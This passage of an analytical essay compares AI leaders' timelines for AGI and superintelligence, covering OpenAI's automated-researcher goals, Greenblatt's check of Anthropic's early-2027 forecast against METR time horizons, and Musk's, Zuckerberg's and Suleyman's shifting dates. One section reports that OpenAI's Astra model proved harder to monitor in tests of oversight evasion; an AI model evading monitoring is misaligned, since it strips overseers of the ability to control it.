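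Mark Chen, the chief research officer, has said that about 20% of the work is left. This sounds more precise than Brockman's view, but it doesn't give a date, and its meaning depends on what Chen is measuring. OpenAI is nearly 11 years old. If the first 80% took all that time and the pace stays the same, the last 20% will take another two to three years. If progress is speeding up, it could take months. If Chen is measuring intelligence, which Altman says grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used, the last 20% could require far more resources than everything before it.

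The substantive disagreement is about learning. Hassabis lists continual learning among the abilities AI still lacks. Stratechery's interviewer raised a similar view with Brockman, asking whether AGI would need a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He cares whether the system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt, not whether it does so by changing its internal parameters or by writing notes to itself and reading them later. He said notes had worked far better than he thought reasonable.

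For many jobs he may be right. An assistant that writes down a client's preferences and checks them next time has learned them, as far as the client can tell. It is less clear that notes are enough for skills that people struggle to put into words, which is one reason apprentices practice instead of just reading. An evaluator could test Brockman's standard by giving a model with notes and a new human employee the same month of unfamiliar work and comparing how much each improved.

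### A slower schedule

On September 2, the day before the Astra launch, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He added that from then on the company would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Two weeks later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he repeated that safety, not business pressure, had to set the company's speed.

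None of his earlier forecasts had this condition. It also separates the date when OpenAI has a system from the date when anyone else can use it, which he had mostly treated as the same. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, Axios reported, after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" threshold. It also found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring methods, so under Altman's rule the models after Astra must wait on at least one research problem.

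The condition is sensible, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If 2028 ends without a public superintelligence, OpenAI could say it is still testing one, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

### From AGI to an automated researcher

In his 2015 essay Altman complained that people keep changing the definition of machine intelligence. Once a program could win at chess or Jeopardy, they decided that the problem hadn't been so hard after all. OpenAI has tended to move its own bar the other way. By its older definition, AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and in February 2023 AGI was generally smarter than humans. Two years later, in *Three Observations*, Altman described AGI as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". "Many fields" is less than "most work", and reaching human level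 is less than beating it. A generous judge could have said that the models of 2025 already qualified. (In a footnote he added that he did not intend to change what AGI meant in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.)

As AGI became easier to claim, Altman talked more about what would come after it. In *Reflections* he wrote that OpenAI was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence", and by June 2025 he was describing OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. TIME pointed out that OpenAI's stated mission mentions only AGI, and that for Altman the main difference between AGI and superintelligence is how much a system can speed up scientific discovery.

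In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman had already argued in *The Gentle Singularity* that the most significant use of advanced AI might be to speed up AI research, and had called the help AI tools already gave "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". An automated researcher would be the full version. In a 2026 note, reported by Amir in *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, Altman and Pachocki denied that this was a plan to automate everything.

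An automated researcher is easier to define than AGI or superintelligence. People already do the job, OpenAI employs plenty of them to compare the system with, and the deadline is a particular month. A reasonable test exists, but only OpenAI can run it, on tasks that it picks and grades itself. By contrast, anyone with a ChatGPT subscription can try Astra and decide whether it is AGI, although there is no agreed test for that. On September 29, Altman told the company's developer conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). By its own account, then, OpenAI met the first goal on time.

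Brockman gave Stratechery an example of what AI already contributes. One of OpenAI's models had found ways to improve the design of Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designs itself, and automatic checks confirmed that the changes were correct. With about a month left before a deadline, the engineers chose to get more changes from the model instead of studying the ones they had. When they read the changes afterwards, they found a number that had been on their own list but that they would never have gotten to.

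The model did work that the engineers already knew was worth doing, on a problem where software could check the answer. That is valuable, and roughly what a good intern does. A full researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and recognize a wrong answer without an automatic check. The Jalapeño story doesn't show whether the model can do either.

If OpenAI builds a full automated researcher, its models should start improving faster than the growth in its compute would explain, which outsiders could look for. Altman has written of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year", a tenfold speedup. To meet his dates, OpenAI would seem to need something close to that, because he puts the automated researcher in March 2028 and early superintelligence at the end of that year, about nine months later. At ten times the normal pace, OpenAI could do seven and a half years of research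 in that time, compared with a year and a half at twice the normal pace, and that might be enough to get from one to the other. But automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need compute, so making the researchers ten times faster would probably speed up the research by less than that.

The schedule also leaves little room for delay. A nine-month delay would push the automated researcher back to the date Altman gave for early superintelligence. Brockman told Stratechery that when engineers wait for AI to take over a piece of their work, it always "takes a little bit longer than you expect for the AI to get there".

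## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic published a forecast that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. That is about a year before OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher, and powerful AI would be harder to build because it would have to automate most other intellectual work as well as AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined the forecast in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* At the time, he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. His analysis includes a month-by-month schedule that progress would roughly have to follow for Anthropic to be right, and most of that schedule is now in the past.

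### Amodei's dates

Dario Amodei has given several versions of the forecast, and they differ more in strength than in date.

| Date of statement | Where | Strength of claim | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could", but might take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | Davos | two to three years away | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2025 | Statement on the Paris AI summit | "possibly" by the first date, "almost certainly" by the second | 2026 or 2027; 2030 |
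| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog | "we expect" | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably more | 2027 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | about 50% for the first window, 90% for the second | February 2027 to February 2029; by February 2036 |

In the Paris statement, Amodei compared powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote that it would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. A year later he told Patel that he was about 90% sure it would arrive within ten years. Someone who is almost certain of an event by 2030 should be more than 90% sure of it by 2036, so either the Paris wording was too strong or Amodei had become less confident.

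He also told Patel he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one or two years, or perhaps one to three. Taken literally, the narrower range puts his median date around February 2028 and the wider one around February 2029. Either way, by early 2026 Amodei no longer seemed to think that powerful AI was more likely than not by early 2027, which the phrase "we expect" had implied. He has since called for a slowdown, which would delay powerful AI further.

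His remaining doubt in that interview was partly about disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips. The rest was about work that nobody can check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel, but he was much more confident about programming.

According to Greenblatt, Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like its official forecast. In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he now believed AI would fully automate AI research in the present era. He called this a reluctant view because he felt dwarfed by its implications. Full automation of AI research is only one part of powerful AI, though probably the part that matters most for when it arrives.

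Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief scientist of Anthropic, gave a slightly later date. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, or between late 2027 and late 2028. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as early as the official date, although he thought many employees expected it only somewhat later.

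### "Will emerge" and "could emerge"

Anthropic's official date comes from its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic gave different forecasts in its formal submission and in its blog post about the submission, and Greenblatt compared them in a footnote.

Anthropic wrote in the blog post that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In its submission to the White House, it wrote that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". People usually quote the stronger sentence from the blog post as if Anthropic had sent it to the White House.

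Between the two sentences, "will" became "could", "as soon as" turned the date into the start of a range, and dropping "early" added at least six months to the end of the window. The blog post also attributed its forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei made only the weaker "as early as" claim.

However, the submission also contains a strong claim: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Greenblatt took this to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029, when President Trump's term ends, and so a fairly high chance by mid-2027. He added that someone could believe the claim and still think there is only about a 25% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

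If powerful AI arrives in November 2027, the blog post will have been wrong and the submission right. Greenblatt treated Anthropic's forecast as a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. On that reading, a miss would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment, but he wrote that people who made the forecast should still admit the miss.

### What would count as powerful AI

Amodei's description of powerful AI is vivid but hard to test. He describes an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and giving people instructions, and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. It can also do tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks". Greenblatt pointed out that this could mean either the time a skilled person would need or the time the AI spends working. If the AI works ten times as fast as a person, a week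 of its work would equal about ten weeks of human work.

To operationalize the forecast, meaning to restate it so that observers could agree on whether it came true, he asked what such a system could automate. He settled on three things:

- AI research and development (R&D). The AI could push AI forward with almost no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would.
- Other scientific R&D that people can do remotely. In most of the relevant fields, the AI could take over nearly all of this work at any one company, once it had enough background information.
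- White-collar work. The AI could do the vast majority of jobs that people can do remotely.

There might not be enough compute to do all of this everywhere at once, but Greenblatt guessed there would be enough for more than a quarter of the white-collar work in America that people could do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This gives Anthropic two extra months, since he took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year. The first of the three is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at an AI company and can see whether human researchers still have work to do. Outsiders might find out later, because Anthropic never promised to release powerful AI as soon as the company had it.

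### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

In November 2025, Greenblatt thought AI at least as capable as the powerful AI Anthropic forecast was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. But he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and he thought meeting that date would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough.

Greenblatt began by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, which gave a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, or only three hours at an 80% success rate. The 16-hour figure was probably too high for work inside AI companies, because METR's tasks are tidier than what engineers do there. He guessed that a model's horizon on a company's own engineering tasks was about half its horizon on METR's.

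Automating engineering also requires more than a long time horizon. METR compares models with good software engineers, not with the best research engineers at AI companies, and AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. The whole job would also require many unusual skills that most individual tasks don't. After automating engineering, researchers would still have to automate AI research and then build AI that is excellent at almost everything. Greenblatt thought those last two steps together might take one to four years, though he had some sympathy for the view that they would go quickly.

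He answered several arguments that progress would outrun the trend. AI might speed up AI research long before it could do all of it, but he calculated that making engineers effectively ten times faster would make overall AI progress only about 70% faster, because research also needs compute and ideas. The trend might bend upwards as models learned to recover from their own mistakes, but it would have to bend very sharply, and within the next two doublings. A breakthrough might come, but he thought ones big enough to break the trend happened closer to once a decade than once every couple of years.

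He was more sympathetic to the argument that AI had been able to do useful programming on its own for only about 18 months, so another 18 months at that rate might be enough to automate engineering. This persuaded him to give a 15% chance to AI making engineers at AI companies more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026, one of the most important estimates in his post.

### A schedule for 2026

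Anthropic had made hardly any predictions about the steps leading to powerful AI, apart from Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code. So Greenblatt wrote his own schedule of those steps, working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027.

He based it on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that other forecasters had published in April 2025. He judged that powerful AI arrives in that scenario in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought the real world was about four months behind, at the scenario's June 2025 stage. Real progress would therefore have to cover 27 months of the scenario in the 17 months to early 2027, so he shortened the gaps between its milestones to about 60% of their length and then adjusted some by judgment.

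| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | half of company engineering tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | not comparable | all or nearly all research engineering |
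| February 2027 | not comparable | all or nearly all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | not comparable | powerful AI |

A "five times" speedup means that AI is as useful to the company as having all its research engineers do everything, including meetings, five times faster.

The schedule requires the time horizon to double about every two months between October and March, growing from 1.5 hours to an eight-hour day. It then has to double three times in a row, each taking less than a month, to reach two working weeks by June.

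Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought December 2026 would look about the way the schedule described March 2026, with engineers working 1.75 times faster and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long.

### Checking the time horizons

In early March 2026 the schedule looked surprisingly good. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest model, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Half of that, six hours, was not far short of the one-day mark. But Opus 4.6 could do so many of the tasks that METR could no longer measure it well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this much too conservative.

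By November METR had longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the old and new tasks are comparable, Cotra's January guess of 24 hours was close after all.

Greenblatt's conversion factor of 0.5 turns 27 hours into 13.5 hours of company engineering work. This is between the schedule's marks for March (one day) and June (two weeks), but much closer to March's. If task length doubled at a steady rate between those marks, the schedule would have reached 13.5 hours by early April, more than seven months before METR published its results. The September mark was tasks of many months. If that means at least three months, or about 500 working hours, it was still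 more than 35 times what public models could do in November.

They were ahead of Greenblatt's own forecast, though. The fair comparison is 27 hours with 16, because both numbers refer to METR's tasks, and METR's result came more than a month before the end of the year.

He had said in advance that if progress fell between his forecast and the schedule, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and Anthropic should probably expect it later.

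The exact horizon is uncertain, but probably not by enough to put the forecast back on schedule. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change the doubling time. With an error that large, November's 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Half of 62 hours is 31, which is still less than one working week.

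The conversion factor is less certain. By spring 2026, Greenblatt thought horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, which would reduce 27 hours to between 9 and 13.5. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap was far wider. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work, he calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

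Those ratios can't simply replace the 0.5, because the 0.5 is for a 50% success rate and because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader capability index. OpenAI's data also allow a more direct comparison. The company reported that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably in or near that range. The schedule passed three hours in about December 2025. If Anthropic's models do no better on Anthropic's tasks than OpenAI's models do on OpenAI's, progress is nearly a year behind the forecast.

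METR's November tasks differ from the ones Greenblatt used for his trend line, so some of the difference between 16 hours and 27 may come from the tasks rather than the models. METR also counted only public models, while the forecast covers any model Anthropic has, released or not.

### Easy to check, hard to judge

In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He published the update in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He didn't give a new figure for Anthropic's forecast, but the update still left powerful AI by early 2027 very unlikely, since most of that probability must fall after mid-2027.

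He had changed his mind mainly because of big software projects in which a computer can easily check the work. An AI can write a set of tests and then keep improving its program until it passes them, so a mistake along the way does little harm. He estimated that the best public models already had a 50% horizon of a month to several years on projects of this kind that needed no new ideas. He had expected these horizons to be about four times as long as those on METR's tasks, but they now seemed about 20 times as long.

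AI may even have been ahead of this part of Anthropic's schedule. Greenblatt had written that by October or November 2026, AI should usually be able to complete projects like rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch. (A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run.) By March of that year, Claude had written a compiler for C, an older and simpler language, almost entirely on its own. That project is easier, and one success doesn't show that AI can usually complete such projects, but it came more than half a year before the deadline.

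But unlike writing a compiler, most AI research requires someone to choose an experiment, pay for the compute to run it, and decide what the result means. When Greenblatt tried to automate his own small safety projects, his biggest obstacle was that the models had poor judgment and rated weak work too highly. He compensated by having them do the work more thoroughly than a person would.

In November, METR tested models' judgment directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Amodei had told Patel he was unsure about this kind of work, and designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research.

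AI also appears to be some way from meeting the third item in Greenblatt's definition, white-collar work. The research organization Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its capability index, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but Amodei's definition requires skill beyond that of the most capable people in the world, which is a higher standard than Epoch's.

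### How fast Anthropic's research is going

The best evidence for Anthropic's forecast comes from METR, whose staff spent months inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research, with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be.

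Greenblatt calculated in 2025 that making engineers ten times faster would produce an overall speedup of 1.7 times. If METR is right and his calculation holds, Anthropic has already reached a level that he gave only a 15% chance of being reached by the end of 2026, and it has passed the fivefold mark that the schedule set for September.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, got to about tenfold by a different route. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments, and in a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

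$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same compute, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times as much labor. Cotra then raised this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She called the number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, but they had to guess how long the same work would have taken them without AI. Cotra's tenfold figure covers all of the researchers' labor, so it is not quite the same measure as the schedule's fivefold figure for engineering alone.

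Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup was five months ahead of that scenario. If those months are counted from October 2026, the scenario reaches this speedup in about March 2027, and Greenblatt's compressed version reaches it in November or December 2026. By this measure, Anthropic was slightly ahead of the schedule its forecast requires, but by the time horizons of public models it was more than seven months behind.

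Both could be true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the acceleration is clear only when one includes Anthropic's internal models, which METR's time horizons leave out ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). People also supply the judgment that the models lack. A researcher who picks the experiments and hands a dozen easily checked jobs to AI could get far more done even if the AI could not finish a two-week project alone. But the schedule has AI doing nearly all the research itself by February, which requires more than a large speedup for human researchers.

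Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the twofold figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, is no more than Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

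Even forecasters who accept METR's central estimate mostly don't expect powerful AI by early 2027. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. Greenblatt defines powerful AI as more capable still, about halfway between such an AI and one that can do all remote work.

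Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quoted, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of the year. That would be too late for the blog post's timeline and for Greenblatt's July deadline. It would still be consistent with the forecast that Anthropic actually sent to the White House, which said "could" and allowed for all of 2027.

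## xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese labs

Several of the deadlines in Elon Musk's forecasts have already passed, so the forecasts don't need a month-by-month schedule like the one Greenblatt wrote for Anthropic's. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and announced his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refuses to treat AGI as a milestone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and most leaders of the Chinese labs say they are building AGI or superintelligence but seldom say when it will arrive.

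### Musk's dates

| Date of statement | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 |
| May 2022, repeated in 2023 | AGI | 2029 |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| April 2024 | the same | around the end of 2025 |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 |
| June 2025 | digital superintelligence | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| December 2025 | AGI at xAI | perhaps as soon as 2026 |
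| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI ahead of humans in all fields | end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Musk made the 2020 forecast in an interview that Swarajya (2020) credits to the New York Times and that The Irish Times' *Elon Musk* also carried. He said that working with AI at Tesla had given him confidence in the forecast. He added that this didn't mean "everything goes to hell in five years", only that things would get "unstable or weird".

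By 2022 he was more cautious. He wrote that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised not to have AGI by then, a forecast that The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) said might be his most ridiculous yet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet against it. Other experts joined in and raised the stake to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, recounted. To win, Musk would have needed AI to do at least three of five things:

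- follow the plot and characters of a film
- answer questions about a novel reliably, including what the text only implies
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check

Musk never answered. He might have done well to accept, because 2029 no longer looks ridiculous. Hassabis's latest window ends in October 2029, and the compiler Claude has since written was a far harder task than writing 10,000 lines of code, though it had bugs. AI is still a long way from passing the kitchen test, but Musk would need only three of the five to win.

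Elon Musk brought his predicted date forward by four years. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reported the prediction he made in March 2024, and Cheddar reported the one he made that April in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced his reasoning in full. Musk said that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing tenfold at least every nine months, that software was also improving, and that the curve "looks insane".

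At that rate, AI hardware would have grown about 200-fold between the interview and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown roughly two- to threefold a year, which comes to less than tenfold over the same period. So Musk was wrong about the hardware. Even with the right figure, he couldn't have worked out how much compute an AI needs to be smarter than any human. Altman's argument from the logarithm of resources has the same gap.

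The collection *2025 in AI predictions* rated the resulting forecast "mostly false". It also quotes his 2025 forecast that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come before the end of that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Read strictly, this is the boldest forecast by any leader of a frontier developer, since it combines the most demanding definition with an early date and certainty.

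Musk has separately forecast when AI will be smarter than all humans combined. In April 2024 he said this was five years away. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said 2030 or 2031, "call it 5 years from now", according to PPC Land. The predicted date had slipped by 21 months, the same as the time between the two forecasts. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported another five-year forecast that July, though "human intelligence" could mean one person's intelligence or everyone's combined.

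A forecast that stays five years away can be reasonable if AGI depends on a discovery that is equally likely every year, because the expected wait then stays the same until somebody makes it. But Musk thinks AI is improving exponentially, in which case the wait should get shorter.

After 2025 ended, Elon Musk became slightly less definite about his timeline. World Economic Forum (2026) quotes him as saying that "we might have" AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and PPC Land gives 2027 as his latest date. A few days earlier, according to Fortune (2026), he had said without qualification that AGI would arrive in 2026.

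On August 31 Musk wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital "that doesn't require shaping atoms" at a superhuman level. Marcus objected that Musk had quietly pushed his 2024 forecast back two years. That is mostly fair, although the new forecast is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, and harder because it requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on both forecasts and got no reply.

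Three weeks later, Musk extended the forecast to all fields and added a year to the deadline. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) gives the date as the end of 2027 or 2028, while *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) gives 2028 as the latest date. Musk was responding to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had suggested that science would increasingly depend on computing, so "all fields" may mean only scientific fields.

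Then, on November 22, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as Mark (2026), in *Elon Musk*, recorded. If he was using his own 2025 definition, the "for sure" forecast came true with five weeks to spare, and the forecast he had made in September was already out of date. He probably wasn't. A news item that srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, reposted has him using the same welcome that day for a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. He had also declared that the singularity had arrived in the summer, a few weeks before Altman did, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

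### Grok 5

Most of these forecasts are about AI in general, but for his own company Musk ties AGI to the Grok 5 model. In September 2025 he wrote that xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5 and that he had never thought so before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025). TechRadar expected the model by the end of that year. In October Musk put the chance at 10%. In December he told xAI's staff that the company could have AGI within a couple of years, and maybe in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

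By September 2026 Grok 5 still wasn't out. When someone asked Musk how close the next model, Grok 4.8, would be to AGI, he replied that AGI "will be Grok 5", according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Eleven months earlier he had put the chance at 10%. The new forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong until he releases Grok 5, and he decides when to do that.

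xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and he has made a similar claim for his carmaker. In March 2026 he said Tesla would be "one of the companies" to reach AGI, and probably the first to put it in a humanoid robot, as reported by Molla (2026), in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*.

Some evidence suggests that Musk's dates follow his companies' needs. His forecast moved from 2029 to 2025 after he founded xAI, and when he repeated it in April 2024 he was seeking an $18 billion valuation for the company, according to Morris (2024). But he had already given a timeline of less than five years in 2020, when xAI didn't exist and he was mostly warning people about AI. He is also fairly frank about where xAI stands. In the September 2026 exchange, he rated Grok 4.7 level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not with the newer 5.1, and thought Grok 4.9 might match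 OpenAI's Astra. He therefore expected xAI to reach AGI about three models later, even though by his own account it was behind its rivals.

### Zuckerberg's open-ended timeline

In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence and make it widely available, but he didn't initially say when. He said the company would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the work by the end of the year. He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition of general intelligence and cared more about the breadth of a system's abilities. He also wasn't sure that crossing any particular threshold would feel profound, which may explain why he didn't predict a date.

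He has been more willing to give dates for AI programming. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that could do the work of a mid-level engineer that year. Later in 2025 he guessed that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within 12 to 18 months. *2025 in AI predictions* lists that guess under 2026. Neither prediction was about general intelligence, and both deadlines have passed or are about to.

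In June 2025 Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had founded Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake for about $14.3 billion. The following month Zuckerberg wrote in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight". As evidence, he said Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly so far.

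The only timeframe in Mark Zuckerberg's letter is "the rest of this decade", which he thought was likely to be decisive for whether superintelligence would empower individuals or replace large parts of the workforce. He doesn't predict that superintelligence will exist by 2030, though it would be strange for its path to be settled long before it arrived. He also uses the word in an unusual way. He describes personal superintelligence as an assistant that knows its user well and helps with the user's goals, which sounds more like a product than a level of intelligence.

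That October he told Meta's investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five to seven years or longer, and that Meta should build its data centers early to be ready for the most optimistic case. He didn't say which group he agreed with, and the plan doesn't depend on it. A company might prepare for early superintelligence while thinking it fairly unlikely, as long as it could use the chips for something else in the meantime.

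At the start of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said he was looking forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world in 2026", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026). Any progress would count as "advancing", so the statement does not forecast when superintelligence will arrive, even though it names a year. Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year.

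The timing of Zuckerberg's change of language suggests that Meta's competitive position had a lot to do with it. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed many developers. Within three months he was saying that superintelligence was coming into sight, and he was hiring researchers from OpenAI and other rivals who wanted to work on it. But he named no year even then, when a short deadline would have been the best recruiting pitch, and that counts against this explanation. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, was also free to say in public that language models would never lead to superintelligence.

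### Two views at Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who heads Microsoft AI, used to be cautious about dates. In December 2024 he told The Verge that AGI might be plausible within two to five hardware generations. At 18 to 24 months per generation, that is three to ten years, or roughly the end of 2027 to the end of 2034. He thought the uncertainty was so high that categorical declarations seemed "ungrounded".

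His later forecasts are shorter and mostly concern something narrower than AGI. In a 2025 remark quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, he said AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" and that "we basically have that by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2026. In METR's sense of a time horizon, this isn't close, since 27 hours doubled any number of times is still finite. Perhaps he meant an AI that keeps working until someone tells it to stop. That forecast is more reasonable, though an AI that runs for a month may not do a month's worth of good work.

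In November 2025 Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft and told Reuters that he had a line of sight to "medical superintelligence" in two to three years. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months (February to August 2027).

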